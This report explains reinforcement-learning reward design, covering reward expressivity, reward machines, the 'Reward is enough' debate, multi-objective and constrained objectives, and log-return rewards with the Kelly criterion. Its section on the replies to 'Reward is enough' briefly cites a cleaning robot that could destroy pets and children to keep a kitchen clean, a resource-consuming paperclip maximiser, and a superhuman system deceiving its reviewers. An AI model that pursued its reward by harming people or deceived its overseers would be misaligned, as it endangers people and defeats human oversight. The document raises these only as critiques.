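Abel and colleagues used the program to estimate how common inexpressible tasks are. For each data point, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies and counted how many a reward could express. The default environment had four states, three actions and γ = 0.95, and they varied its size, its randomness, the discount factor and the acceptable policies. In nearly every setting, some tasks could not be expressed by any reward. The expressible share was higher under the relaxed standard. It fell as the number of acceptable policies grew, and most strikingly as those policies became more different from one another.

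The rule about permitted actions explains why it matters how much the policies differ. If two policies differ in only one state, combining their choices produces no new policy. If they differ in all four states, and both visit all four, a reward that makes both optimal also makes the 14 other combinations of their choices optimal.

So inexpressible tasks also arise outside contrived cases. But designers do not pick sets of policies at random, and the environments were tiny, so these shares are a poor guide to how often designers will face the problem. Abel and colleagues warn that the trends may be specific to the environments they chose.

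They also tested whether an agent can learn from a reward designed by the program. They used the four-by-three grid with a goal and a fire, and made 35% of moves slip sideways. Alice accepted two extremely cautious policies. Under these policies, an agent next to the fire aims at right angles to the direction it needs to go and moves forward only when it slips. The agent learned by Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the return from each action in each state. Under the designed reward, it soon found an acceptable policy. Under the usual reward of 1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it settled on slightly different behaviour.

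This confirms that the designed reward works, but the method is not practical. To calculate the reward, Alice needed the transition probabilities and a list of the policies she would accept, and she could have programmed one of those policies into the agent instead.

### When the designer does not know the environment

If Alice is unsure which environment Bob will face but has a list of candidates, she can put the constraints for all of them into one linear program, which finds a single reward that works in all of them if one exists. Abel and colleagues prove that there may be none, even when each environment has a suitable reward of its own.

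In a simplified version of the example, a robot starts at random in either a hall or a kitchen and has two buttons. In building X, button 1 keeps it in its current room and button 2 moves it to the other. In building Y, the buttons are swapped. Alice wants the robot to press 1 in the hall and 2 in the kitchen in both buildings. The robot then ends up staying in the hall in building X and in the kitchen in building Y. If rewards depend only on the room, the hall must be worth more than the kitchen in building X and less in building Y.

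The proof covers only rewards that depend on the current state alone. A reward that also depends on the action solves the example, because 0 for the correct button and −1 for the wrong one works in both buildings. Abel and colleagues suspect that rewards on state and action cannot express some other tasks, but give no example. Their conclusion that Alice must know precisely which environment Bob will inhabit is therefore stronger than the example supports.

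The case is clearer for what Skalse and Abate call modal tasks, which depend on what the agent could do as well as on what it does. An example is "always be able to return to the start", which an agent can follow without ever going back. One version of the task gives a reward of 1 for reaching a goal and −1 for entering any state from which the agent cannot return to the start.

If Alice knows the building, she can find the one-way doors and attach the penalty to the rooms behind them, which gives an ordinary Markov reward. In another building, the same doors may open from both sides, and the penalty would then keep the agent out of harmless rooms. Skalse and Abate prove that every modal task has an equivalent ordinary reward in each environment, but that no single ordinary reward works in all environments unless the task doesn't depend on the environment.

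The proof is two lines long and follows almost directly from the definitions. Their informal argument matters more. They argue that listing the dangerous rooms in advance takes detailed knowledge of the environment, and that designers use reinforcement learning largely to avoid needing that knowledge.

Modal tasks could be useful for safety. If a designer trains a robot in a simulation and penalises it only for entering unsafe states, the robot may learn to work right beside an unsafe state. A small error in the simulation could then cause an accident. Penalising any state from which the robot could quickly reach an unsafe one leaves a safety margin.

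Skalse and Abate sketch a way to learn such tasks but have not tested it. While learning the main task, the agent also estimates how well it could do at a side task, such as getting back to the start. The designer multiplies the main reward by a number that drops to 0 when the side task becomes impossible. Q-learning can make this estimate while the agent works on the main task, if the agent explores enough.

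### Putting the past into the state

No reward on the current state can express the lights task or the direction task, because the state leaves out something the agent did earlier. The remedy is state augmentation, which also worked for the two button presses. Alice adds the last colour to the state and rewards the robot whenever the new colour is different. The drawback is that the robot now has five states to learn about instead of two: the hall at the start, and each room with each previous colour.

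Adding memory to the state is a good answer to the practical problem, and it is consistent with the theorem, which concerns a fixed set of states. However, somebody still has to decide what to remember. Adding the whole history would always be enough, but there are too many possible histories to learn about.

A reward machine keeps track of only the parts of the history that the reward depends on. It has a finite set of machine states, one of which is the starting state. After each step in the environment, the machine's current state and the relevant events from that step, such as "found ore", determine its next state and the reward. The designer also supplies a labelling function, which specifies the events that each step produces.

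Corazza, Gavran and Neider (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines*, use a mining game on a grid. Reduced to two stages, the errand is to pick up ore and take it to market:

| Machine state | Event | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty-handed | reaches market | Empty-handed | 0 |
| Empty-handed | finds ore | Carrying ore | 0 |
| Carrying ore | reaches market | Finished | 1 |

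Any other event leaves the machine state unchanged and gives a reward of 0. The same step onto the market square earns 0 or 1 depending on what happened before, so a reward that depends only on the agent's position can't express the errand, but one that also depends on the machine state can.

In the full game, the agent must first find equipment. Platinum then sells for 1.1 and gold for 1, and stepping into a trap ends the run with nothing. The machine needs four states before the finish, so the agent must learn about four versions of every square.

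An agent that knows the reward machine can partly offset this drawback. Rodrigo Toro Icarte and colleagues, who introduced reward machines, adapted Q-learning to update the estimates for every machine state after each step. An agent that enters the market without ore can work out that the same step with ore would have earned 1, and it learns from both cases at once.

### Noisy rewards, counting and hidden memory

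An ordinary reward machine outputs fixed numbers, but the price of ore may vary from day to day. An agent that has to learn the machine from experience may then keep adding states to explain random differences in price. Corazza and colleagues, in an extended version of a 2022 conference paper, let each transition output a probability distribution. Only the average of each distribution affects which policy is best, so their algorithm looks for the smallest machine that fits the observed rewards to within a known margin of error. It revises the machine whenever a new run contradicts it.

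They ran each method ten times on the mining game and on a farming game, both with noisy rewards. Their algorithm learned the optimal policy in both games, while an earlier method that assumes noise-free rewards timed out in both. Without noise, the methods did equally well. The agent must be given the maximum size of the noise in advance, and the noise must be small enough that rewards with different averages can still be told apart.

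Finite machines also cannot count without limit. A designer can build one for "see A three times, then B three times", but not for "see A any number of times, then B the same number of times". *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli, 2025) uses a language that can store and compare numbers. In one task, the agent reads a number N from 1 to 10, visits two other letters, and then has to visit the letter D exactly N times. The agents learned the task for every N. The machines used for comparison failed when N was above 3, because the designers had defined them only up to 3.

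With the longer memory, a stored number can take infinitely many values, so Q-learning with a table is no longer guaranteed to find the best policy. The agent also has to see what the machine has stored. When Donnelly and colleagues hid the machine state, the same step seemed to earn different rewards at random, and the agent did not learn the task reliably even with N fixed at 1.

These machines can be enriched so much that they become redundant. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026) criticizes an earlier design for letting rewards depend on everything that had happened so far, which in theory makes the machine unnecessary.

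Often the agent has no ready-made summary of the past and has to learn what to remember. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen, 2026) studies this with a grid that the agent must cross along an invisible path. A wrong step sends it back to the beginning, but the path stays the same, so it can succeed by remembering which squares were safe. It receives a reward of 1 at the goal and no reward before that.

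A machine with a single state before the finish is enough to produce this reward, because the agent is rewarded only for reaching the goal. The agent still needs to remember the path, and the reward does not directly help it learn to do so. Five types of neural network with memory succeeded in only 14% to 20% of attempts. A bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations raised two of them to 56% and 63%, but the LSTM and GRU, two older and widely used designs, reached only 17% and 18%. With the bonus, a network without memory fell from 6% to almost zero, because it explored more but could not remember what it had explored.

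## Several objectives and a single number

Memory lets a single reward express many goals that it otherwise couldn't, but it helps less when a designer wants several things at once. Bowling and colleagues imagine a driverless taxi that should be safe, punctual and energy-efficient. To train it in the usual way, the designer has to combine these aims into one number. Researchers disagree about how much this loses, and the best-known dispute began with a claim about intelligence.

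### The claim that reward is enough

Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton (2021) propose in *Reward is enough* that intelligence and its abilities "can be understood as subserving the maximisation of reward". Their claim is about the abilities an agent develops while pursuing a goal, whereas the reward hypothesis is about which goals a reward can express.

"Reward is enough" argues that a rich environment makes even a simple reward hard to maximise. Suppose an agent receives 1 for every round pebble it collects. To collect many, it may have to recognise pebbles, find beaches, understand tides, persuade people to help and eventually set up a company. Many other rewards would demand similar abilities, so the choice of reward may matter little to whether intelligence emerges. The paper's main example is AlphaZero, a program that received 1 for winning a game, −1 for losing and nothing before the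 end. It found new openings in Go and learned to balance attack and defence, although nobody gave it a separate objective for either.

TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) calls the claim "so vague as to be almost meaningless". This is a fair criticism of the words "can be understood as", because almost any behaviour maximises some reward. But Silver and colleagues also conjecture that a powerful learning agent in a complex enough environment would in practice become generally intelligent, and this conjecture could turn out to be false. Slides from a 2025 course at McGill University describe the paper more modestly as "a thought experiment".

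The paper briefly addresses conflicting aims, arguing that a single reward can represent "weighted combinations of objectives" and that a solution to the general problem would also cover the special case of learning with several objectives.

### Two replies

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) reply in *Scalar reward is not enough* that the single reward is the special case, since it is a list of rewards with one entry. They accept that one reward could produce knowledge, learning and imitation, but doubt that it could produce the full range of human social behaviour and language, where a speaker may want to persuade someone without losing their trust.

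They are right about which case is more general, but the example of trust is weak. A pebble collector that needs the same helpers tomorrow also has a reason to keep their trust, so a single long-term reward can create this conflict.

They also argue that animals have separate drives, such as hunger, thirst and avoiding pain, and that the brain does not trade these off at a fixed rate, because food is worth more to a hungry animal. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) criticizes the reward hypothesis but rejects this argument against it. If the state includes how hungry the animal is, one reward function can give the same meal different values.

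Objectives that differ in urgency are also hard to combine into a single reward. Vamplew and colleagues point out that pain needs an immediate response, while hunger can wait for hours. Suppose relief from pain is worth 3 with a discount factor of 0.5, and food is worth 1 with a discount factor of 0.9. Relief is the better choice now, but two steps ahead, relief is worth 0.75 and food 0.81. The best plan therefore changes with time even if the state does not. Skalse and Abate cite a 2022 proof by Pitis and two colleagues that this can happen when rewards with different discount factors are added together. Including a clock in the state would let a single reward represent the plan.

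Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, objects on wider grounds. The original paper gives the example of a kitchen robot that maximises cleanliness and so has to learn to handle utensils and persuade children to make less mess. Glukhov replies that the robot could also keep the kitchen clean by destroying the utensils, the pets and the children. The designer has to forbid this in advance and check the rules again whenever the family gets a new pet. Glukhov adds that people often do not maximise reward, since the typical innovator can expect to gain little or nothing and the typical criminal would earn more over a lifetime by doing something else.

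The examples about people mostly treat reward as money. Silver and colleagues could also count fulfilment or status as reward, but that would make their claim even vaguer. A robot that could carry out the plan in the kitchen example would be very capable, so the example does not refute the claim about abilities, but it is a good argument against building the robot. Vamplew and colleagues make the same point about the pebble collector, which they compare to the well-known thought experiment of a superintelligent machine that uses up all available resources to make paperclips. They find it worrying that a paper calling for general AI does not discuss this danger.

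So neither reply shows that a single reward is not enough to produce intelligence. They argue more convincingly that designers will struggle to put everything they care about into one reward. Whether this is possible is partly a mathematical question, and that part has an answer.

### When several rewards reduce to one

Suppose a taxi has k reward functions, R₁ to R_k, and a policy's returns under them are J₁ to J_k. A multi-objective goal is any rule that ranks policies by these k returns. Skalse and Abate prove that a single Markov reward can give the same ranking, with the same states and discount factor, only if a fixed weighted sum does:

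R(s, a) = w₁R₁(s, a) + … + w_kR_k(s, a)

Conversely, maximising a fixed weighted sum of the objectives is ordinary reinforcement learning, as *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) mentions in passing.

Like the linear program in the previous section, the proof relies on every return being a linear function of the policy's discounted visit counts. This includes J₁ to J_k and J, the return under the single reward. If the goal depends only on J₁ to J_k, two policies with the same values for all of these must also have the same J. Since J is linear and can change only when at least one of J₁ to J_k changes, it must be a weighted sum of them, plus a constant that does not affect the ranking.

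Many natural goals are not weighted sums. Suppose the taxi gets one reward for punctuality and another for saving energy. The motorway scores 10 for punctuality and 0 for energy, and the back roads score 0 for punctuality and 10 for energy. A taxi that tosses a coin to choose the route before each trip averages 5 on both.

| Policy | Punctuality | Energy saving | Worst score | Scores of at least 4 |
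|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Back roads | 0 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Coin toss | 5 | 5 | **5** | **2** |

A designer who ranks policies by their worst score, or by how many of their scores reach 4, puts the coin toss first. No weighted sum of the scores can rank it above both other policies, because its total is always halfway between theirs.

Strict priority fails for a different reason. Suppose punctuality comes first and energy only breaks ties. To separate two equally punctual routes, the weight on energy must be positive. But then a taxi that usually takes the economical route and very occasionally a slower one will score higher than a taxi that always takes the wasteful route, because the energy saved outweighs the tiny loss of average punctuality. Strict priority would rank the second taxi higher because it is more punctual on average.

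Skalse and Abate show that a single reward cannot express any of the three kinds of goal except in degenerate cases. For instance, if one reward always gives the lowest return, ranking policies by their lowest return is the same as maximising that reward.

The theorem resembles a 1955 result by the economist John Harsanyi about groups of people. Harsanyi assumed that each person and the group as a whole judge lotteries by expected utility, and that the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever they give every member the same expected utility. He proved that the group's utility must then be a weighted sum of its members' utilities. In the theorem about rewards, the objectives take the place of the people. Skalse and Abate needed a new proof because an environment may have infinitely many histories and its policies produce only some of the lotteries over them, whereas Harsanyi considered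 all lotteries over a finite set of outcomes.

A familiar objection about fairness also applies here. A parent with one ticket and two children may think it fairer to toss a coin than to give the ticket outright to either child, but no weighted sum of the children's expected utilities ranks the coin toss above both alternatives.

Memory helps if the designer wants the lower of the two scores to be high each day. The taxi can keep the day's two totals in its state and receive the lower one as a reward in the evening. Memory does not help if the designer wants to balance the averages over many days, because any reward, even one that depends on the whole history, gives a random mixture of two policies a return between theirs.

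The same distinction matters for one of Vamplew and colleagues' technical objections, that some good compromises are not optimal under any weights. Suppose a third route scores 4 on both counts. If the weights add up to 1, its total is always 4, while the better of the other two routes totals at least 5. But choosing between those two routes by coin toss gives an average of 5 on each count, which is better than the compromise. So the compromise is worth having only if the designer cares about individual trips or does not want the taxi to choose at random.

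### A limit on the average

In a constrained MDP, the agent maximises its return from one reward while keeping its average return from one or more others within a limit. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (Szepesvári, 2020) presented such problems as a challenge to the hypothesis, and Bowling and colleagues trace the conflict to the independence and continuity axioms. In their example, an agent maximises one reward and must keep the average of another at zero or above. A taxi company faces the same kind of problem if it wants to maximise profit while keeping its average emissions within an allowance.

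| Driving style | Profit per trip | Allowance left over |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | −2 |
| Normal | 4 | 0 |
| Slow | 0 | 2 |

The company prefers normal driving to fast driving because fast driving exceeds the allowance. Now suppose the taxi always drives slowly on half its trips, and the company chooses only how it drives on the rest. With normal driving on the rest, the taxi averages a profit of 2 and stays 1 unit below its allowance. With fast driving, it averages a profit of 5 and uses exactly its allowance, so the company now prefers fast driving. This violates independence, which requires that adding the same slow trips to both options leave the preference unchanged.

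The company's preferences violate continuity. It prefers normal driving to slow and slow to fast, so continuity requires some mixture of normal and fast trips to be exactly as good as slow driving. But any mixture that includes fast trips exceeds the allowance and is worse than slow driving, and without fast trips the taxi always drives normally, which is better than slow.

The company's best policy is to drive fast on half the trips and slowly on the rest. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* argues that a foraging animal with a limited budget of risk can face a similar problem, and may do best by foraging half the time at random. With a single reward, by contrast, at least one of the best policies always involves no randomness.

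Constraints can also express the task from the previous section in which a robot must show different colours in two rooms. One reward counts red lights and another counts green lights, with the kitchen's rewards scaled up to cancel the discount. If the designer requires an average of at least one light of each colour per round trip, the two acceptable policies pass and the other two fail. Skalse and Abate cite a proof by Shuwa Miura that constraints can separate acceptable from unacceptable policies in more cases than a single reward can. In the robot task, however, the constraints also allow a policy that picks colours at random, since it shows one of each on average even though its two lights often match.

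### What a penalty can reproduce

Designers often replace a limit with a penalty. In the taxi example, the single reward would be profit plus λ times the allowance left over, where the designer chooses λ. Fast driving then scores 10 − 2λ, normal driving 4 and slow driving 2λ.

At λ = 2, the taxi always drives fast, and at λ = 3 it always drives slowly. At exactly 2.5, driving fast and driving slowly both score 5, as does every mixture of the two. The company's preferred policy is then optimal, but so is always driving fast. Tuning the weight therefore cannot ensure that the taxi earns as much as it can while staying within the allowance.

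If the best policy involves no mixing, a penalty may be enough. If normal trips earned 6 instead of 4, normal driving would be the best policy within the allowance, and any λ between 2 and 3 would make it the only optimal one. But the right weight depends on the circumstances. If the designer sets λ to 2.5 and the profit from a fast trip later rises from 10 to 12, fast driving scores 7 and the taxi starts to exceed its allowance.

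The designer can also adjust the weight λ during training, raising it while the taxi is over its allowance and lowering it while the taxi is under. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) studies a broad class of goals that includes constrained ones. It shows that no fixed reward on states and actions can express these goals in general, and it reformulates the problem so that the reward changes as the agent learns. The title is accurate in the sense that the agent is maximising a single number at every stage of training.

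### Strict priorities

Strict priority violates continuity but not independence, which makes it easier to handle than a constraint. In 1954 Melvin Hausner proved that preferences satisfying the other three von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms correspond to lists of numbers, ranked the way a dictionary orders words. Such goals are called lexicographic.

Shakerinava and colleagues extend this to sequences of events. When only one outcome is infinitely bad, the first number is minus the probability of disaster, and the second is the average utility, with disaster counted as 0. For example, if a taxi earns 10 and then faces a 10% risk of a fatal crash with nothing more to gain, its utility is (−0.1, 9). The second number is 9 rather than 10 because a crash cancels the taxi's earlier earnings.

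They prove that if the future is discounted, some deterministic policy is optimal from every starting state, as with an ordinary reward. In a constrained MDP, by contrast, the best policy may have to be random and may depend on where the agent starts.

They also compare the approaches on a route-planning problem with an unsafe region between the agent and its target. An agent penalized for entering the region cuts through part of it to save distance. An agent with strict priorities goes all the way round. A constrained agent may do either, depending on how much risk the designer permits.

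Under strict priorities, if avoiding crashes always comes first and a taxi is safest when parked, it will stay parked forever. Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that their approach suits only objectives that nobody would trade off, and that such cases may be uncommon. In practice, an agent that has to estimate risks from experience will rarely find two of them exactly equal, so the second number will rarely matter unless the designer treats small differences as ties.

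In a known environment, a large penalty can often produce the same best policy. Suppose that every policy riskier than the safest adds at least 0.001 to the probability of a crash, and that no policy earns more than 100 extra. Any crash penalty above 100,000 then makes the taxi choose as if safety came first. But the designer has to know both figures in advance to set the penalty.

A formula meant to put some objectives ahead of others can fail to do so. *EvoIdeator* (2026) describes a system that learns to generate scientific ideas from a checklist of nine yes-or-no items, five primary and four secondary. An idea that meets at least four primary items earns one point for each primary item it meets. Any other idea earns one point for each item of either kind, which is intended to encourage progress early in training. An idea that meets all five primary items therefore earns 5, while one that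 meets only three primary items but all four secondary items earns 7. Giving 5 points for each primary item and 1 for each secondary item would rank individual ideas correctly, though not every gamble between them.

### Values without a common scale

A designer may be unable to say which trade-offs are right. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel and colleagues draw on Chang to distinguish incomparable values, such as happiness and justice, from incommensurable ones. Incommensurable values, such as a walk on the beach and a breakfast, have no common unit. Chang observes that a stick can be greater than a billiard ball only in some respect, such as length. Abel and colleagues conclude that a designer who writes down a reward has to assume that all values can be compared and measured in a common unit.

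This seems too strong for incommensurability. Someone can prefer the walk to the breakfast, and decide which gambles between them to accept, without first finding a unit that measures both. Von Neumann and Morgenstern construct utilities from such choices. Incomparability is the more serious difficulty, because it violates completeness.

One reply is that an agent must still choose. If a city asks a program to set its bus timetable and cannot say whether a fairer timetable is better than one that makes people happier overall, the buses must still follow one of them. This shows only that the program needs some way to choose. It could pick at random or keep last year's timetable, without implying that the chosen one is better. A single reward commits the city to much more. If it scores the two timetables equally, saving one dollar on either would decide between them. If it scores one higher,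 it also sets how much money would make the program switch to the other, and the city may not have agreed to that price.

Vamplew and colleagues suggest postponing the choice of trade-off between objectives. The agent keeps its objectives separate and learns a set of policies, each best for some trade-off between them. A person, or a utility function that people can revise, then selects one. If the results are bad, people can see which trade-off was responsible and often select a different policy without retraining the agent. An agent that is unsure which trade-off people would want can ask, or shut down safely. In their example, a parrot gets loose in an automated factory whose control system has never had to weigh an animal's safety against damaged products. If the parrot flies straight at the production line, there is no time to ask, so the system has to act on its own and report what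 it did.

Vamplew and colleagues do not test this proposal, and they concede that a superhuman system might deceive the people reviewing it. But the proposal has a practical advantage over choosing weights in advance, because people can often recognise a bad trade-off when they see its results, even if they could not have said what the weights should be.

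## Log returns as a reward

Trading seems to avoid the problem of combining several objectives, because profits and losses are measured in the same unit. The obvious reward for a trading agent is the money it gains or loses at each step, and these rewards add up to its total profit. Many designers instead use the log return, the natural logarithm of the ratio of wealth after a step to wealth before it. (Despite its name, a log return is a reward in this report's terms, and the agent's return is the sum of its log returns.) The two rewards favour different strategies even in a very simple bet.

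### Why designers use logarithms

Investment gains multiply. An asset that rises by 15% and then falls by 15% ends at 97.75% of its original price, because 1.15 × 0.85 = 0.9775. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition. If Wₜ is wealth after step t, then over n steps

ln(W₁/W₀) + ln(W₂/W₁) + … + ln(Wₙ/Wₙ₋₁) = ln Wₙ − ln W₀

The starting wealth is fixed, so an agent that maximises the expected sum of its log returns also maximises the expected logarithm of its final wealth. This objective fits the "cumulative sum" in the reward hypothesis. Liu and Yang (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Factor Investment*, use log returns for this reason. They point out that neither the compound portfolio return nor the Sharpe ratio (average excess portfolio return divided by its standard deviation) is a sum of amounts from each step.

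### One bet at four stakes

Suppose an agent bets the same fraction f of its wealth on a fair coin in every round. It gains 50% of the stake on heads and loses 40% of it on tails. The table shows its wealth after 100 rounds if it starts with 1.

| Stake | Mean wealth | Median wealth | Chance of finishing ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 131 | 0.005 | 14% |
| 50% | 11.8 | 1 | 46% |
| 25% | 3.5 | 1.86 | 69% |
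| 12.5% | 1.9 | 1.59 | 82% |

Expected wealth grows by a factor of 1 + 0.05f in each round, so an agent that maximises it stakes everything. But one win and one loss multiply that agent's wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so on a typical path it loses about 5.1% a round. It needs at least 56 heads to finish ahead. The mean is high because of a few lucky runs. Runs with about 71 heads contribute the most to it, and the chance of getting at least that many is about 1 in 60,000.

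An agent that maximises expected log wealth chooses f to maximise its average log return per round:

½ ln(1 + 0.5f) + ½ ln(1 − 0.4f) = ½ ln(1 + 0.1f − 0.2f²)

The expression in the last bracket is largest when 0.1 − 0.4f = 0, which gives f = 0.25. Typical growth is then about 0.62% a round. It falls to zero at a stake of 50% and is negative above that, even though every round has a positive expected gain.

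This way of choosing the stake is called the Kelly criterion. In *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, Kelly (1956) studied a gambler who receives tips over a communication channel. At fair odds, the maximum growth rate of the gambler's capital equals the rate at which the channel transmits information. For a bet with two outcomes, the Kelly stake is the expected gain divided by the product of the possible gain and loss, all per dollar staked. Here that is 0.05 / (0.5 × 0.4) = 0.25.

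In *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments*, Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2023) tested PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, on the same bet. They trained one agent on the change in wealth and another on log returns, then ran each 100 times for 1,000 rounds with a starting wealth of 100. The median final wealth was 0.00025 for the first agent and 5,645 for the second. Neither agent had found the best stake for its reward, which was everything for the first and a quarter of its wealth for the second. Those stakes would have given medians of about 10⁻²¹ and about 49,800.

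The first agent's mean over those 100 runs was only 115, although it had been trained to maximise expected wealth. When Baumann and colleagues ran it a million times, the mean rose to about 48,000, because the larger sample included some of the rare runs that end in great wealth.

### How log returns account for risk

A log-return reward penalizes risk, as the change from staking everything to staking a quarter shows. For a small portfolio return r, ln(1 + r) is approximately r − r²/2, so the expected log return is roughly the mean portfolio return minus half its variance.

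Staking everything gives a mean of 0.05 and a variance of 0.2025, so the approximation is −0.051, compared with an exact value of −0.053. Staking a quarter divides the mean by 4 but the variance by 16, so the approximation is 0.0062, which matches the exact value to four decimal places.

The designer cannot adjust this penalty for risk without changing the reward. An even chance of doubling or halving one's wealth has an expected log return of zero, so the agent is indifferent between taking the gamble and doing nothing, though many investors would refuse it.

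The reward also doesn't reflect how the agent reached its final wealth. Suppose an agent stakes a quarter for 20 rounds and gets ten heads and ten tails. If heads and tails alternate, its wealth never falls more than 10% below its previous peak. If the ten heads come first, its wealth more than triples and then falls by 65%. Both runs end 13% ahead, so they have the same return. An investor who would panic and withdraw the money during such a fall, or whose lender would demand repayment, needs a different reward.

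Total ruin is an exception, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. An agent that can borrow, or bet on falling prices, might lose everything in one step. Any chance of ruin makes the expected log return minus infinity, which violates the continuity axiom. In practice the designer has to limit the agent's positions or set a minimum reward.

### Why log wealth is a special case

The log return is a Markov reward, which is surprising given a theorem by Skalse and Abate. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 for each coin it collects, and the designer wants it to be cautious, so has it maximise the expected logarithm of its total reward. The second coin raises the logarithm by 0.69 and the third by only 0.41. A Markov reward can't assign these different values to the two coins unless the state includes the number of coins collected so far.

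The theorem applies more generally to any two Markov rewards on the same states and actions, with the same discount factor of at least 0.5. If their returns rank all trajectories in the same order, one return equals the other multiplied by a positive constant, plus another constant. So, apart from trivial cases, no Markov reward has a return that is the logarithm of another reward's return, and the same holds for the other standard formulas for risk aversion. Skalse and Abate say this is because a Markov reward always has an optimal policy that ignores the past, whereas a cautious agent's willingness to gamble may depend on what it has already won.

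The theorem covers every sequence of states and actions, including those that cannot happen in a particular environment. If only one route leads to each state, as in a branching tree, the designer can transform the return in any way, because the state shows which route the agent took. Skalse and Abate give this exception little weight, for the same reasons as with modal tasks.

The theorem does not apply to log wealth because wealth in the coin bet is not a sum of Markov rewards, unless the state includes wealth. An agent that stakes everything gains $50 on heads if it has $100, and $5 if it has $10. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about the same bet. The log return on heads is ln 1.5 in both cases, so the agent can compute it without knowing its wealth.

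With other utility functions of wealth, the state usually has to include the agent's current wealth. The designer can then reward each step with the change in utility, but the agent has to learn how to act at many levels of wealth, some of which it may rarely reach in training.

The fifth axiom of the Markov reward theorem allows a transition to shrink the importance of later events but not to magnify it. If the state leaves out wealth, maximising expected wealth violates this axiom, because a round that multiplies wealth by 1.5 also makes every later percentage gain worth 1.5 times as much. Maximising the average of −1/W, where W is wealth, violates it too, because a loss magnifies the importance of later rounds. Maximising expected log wealth satisfies it, because wins and losses leave the importance of later rounds unchanged.

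### Details that change what the agent learns

When an agent holds several assets, the designer has to combine them before taking the logarithm. Filos (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning for Portfolio Management*, gives the portfolio's log return as

ln(1 + w₁r₁ + … + wₖrₖ)

where w₁ to wₖ are the shares of wealth in each asset and r₁ to rₖ are the asset returns. It is tempting to take the weighted sum of the assets' log returns instead, but this can ruin the strategy. In the coin bet, the agent's two assets are the bet and cash. The weighted sum has an average of −0.053f, so the best stake is zero and the agent never bets. More generally, an agent that maximises a weighted sum has no reason to diversify, because it does best by putting everything into the asset with the highest expected log return.

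The wealth calculation should include transaction costs. In *CLaC @ FinMMEval 2026 Task 3*, Neagu, Khan and Kosseim (2026) trained agents to trade Bitcoin and Tesla shares. Each day an agent could be long (holding the asset), short (betting that its price would fall) or flat (neither). Every change of position cost 0.2% of the portfolio during training, which lowered that day's log return by about 0.002. At that rate, an agent that changed position on each of 250 trading days would lose 39% of its wealth to costs alone. Whether an action incurs a cost depends on the agent's current position, so Neagu and colleagues included that position in the state.

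With a discount factor γ below 1, the discounted log returns no longer add up to the change in log wealth. The agent instead maximises its expected log wealth at a random stopping time, with a 1 − γ chance of stopping after each step. In the coin bet, the best stake is still 25%, because each stake affects only the log return of its own round.

The discount factor γ does matter when an agent pays now for a later gain. Suppose it can pay 0.2% to switch to an asset whose daily log return will be 0.008 percentage points higher from then on. The switch pays for itself in 25 days. With γ = 0.99, the future gains are worth about 0.8%, so the agent switches. With γ = 0.95, they are worth only about 0.16%, which is less than the cost, so it keeps its current asset. Neagu and colleagues tried both discount factors when tuning their agents.

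They also subtracted the market's log return from the agent's own, and named the result the alpha reward:

rₜ = ln(Vₜ/Vₜ₋₁) − ln(cₜ/cₜ₋₁)

Here V is the value of the portfolio and c is the closing price of the asset. Without discounting, these rewards add up to the logarithm of how far the agent outperformed someone who bought the asset and held it.

This reward has the same best policy as the ordinary log return for any discount factor, although it looks like a different goal. We assume the agent is too small to move prices, so its actions do not affect the amount subtracted. The agent must also have no control over the length of the run, unlike in the corridor with the toll. The table shows the rewards on a day when the price rises by 3%, ignoring costs.

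| Position | Log return | Alpha reward |
|---|---|---|
| Long | 0.030 | 0 |
| Flat | 0 | −0.030 |
| Short | −0.030 | −0.060 |

The gap between any two positions is the same under both rewards, but the noise differs. An agent that is always long gets an alpha reward of exactly zero every day, so it can more easily detect the effect of an occasional change of position. Neagu and colleagues present the reduction in noise as a general benefit, but their formula increases the noise for agents that are flat or short. A flat agent's reward is constant under the log return but moves with the market under the alpha reward, and a short agent's reward fluctuates about twice as much. The alpha reward should therefore help most with assets that the agent holds most of the time. Neagu and colleagues used it to train all the agents they report on, so their results do not show how much it helped.

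### Samuelson's objection

In the long run, with probability approaching 1, an investor who follows the Kelly criterion ends up richer than one who follows any substantially different strategy. The economist Paul Samuelson accepted this but denied that everyone should therefore maximise expected log wealth. Samuelson (2011), in *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences*, first published in 1971, shows that the Kelly strategy is suboptimal at every horizon for anyone whose utility is a power of wealth rather than its logarithm. He repeated the argument in 1979 in *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big*.

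In the coin bet, someone who maximises the expected square root of wealth should stake 50%. After 1,000 rounds, the Kelly investor, who stakes 25%, will be richer than the 50% bettor about 96% of the time. The 50% stake still gives the higher expected square root of wealth, because in the remaining cases that bettor ends up much richer. Someone who maximises the expected value of −1/W, where W is wealth, is more cautious than the Kelly investor and should stake about 12.5%.

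Eden, Samuelson and Steiner (2026), in *The Importance of Unlikely Events*, explain these choices in terms of the outcomes that matter most to each investor. (This is Larry Samuelson, another economist.) Over a long horizon, an investor with a power utility chooses the Kelly portfolio for a distorted set of probabilities. In the coin bet, the person who stakes 50% acts like a Kelly investor who thinks heads has a 56% chance, and the person who stakes 12.5% acts like one who thinks it has a 47% chance. As the number of rounds grows, the probability of seeing either frequency of heads approaches zero, but these unlikely outcomes still determine each person's best choice. Eden and colleagues take no position on whether people should choose this way.

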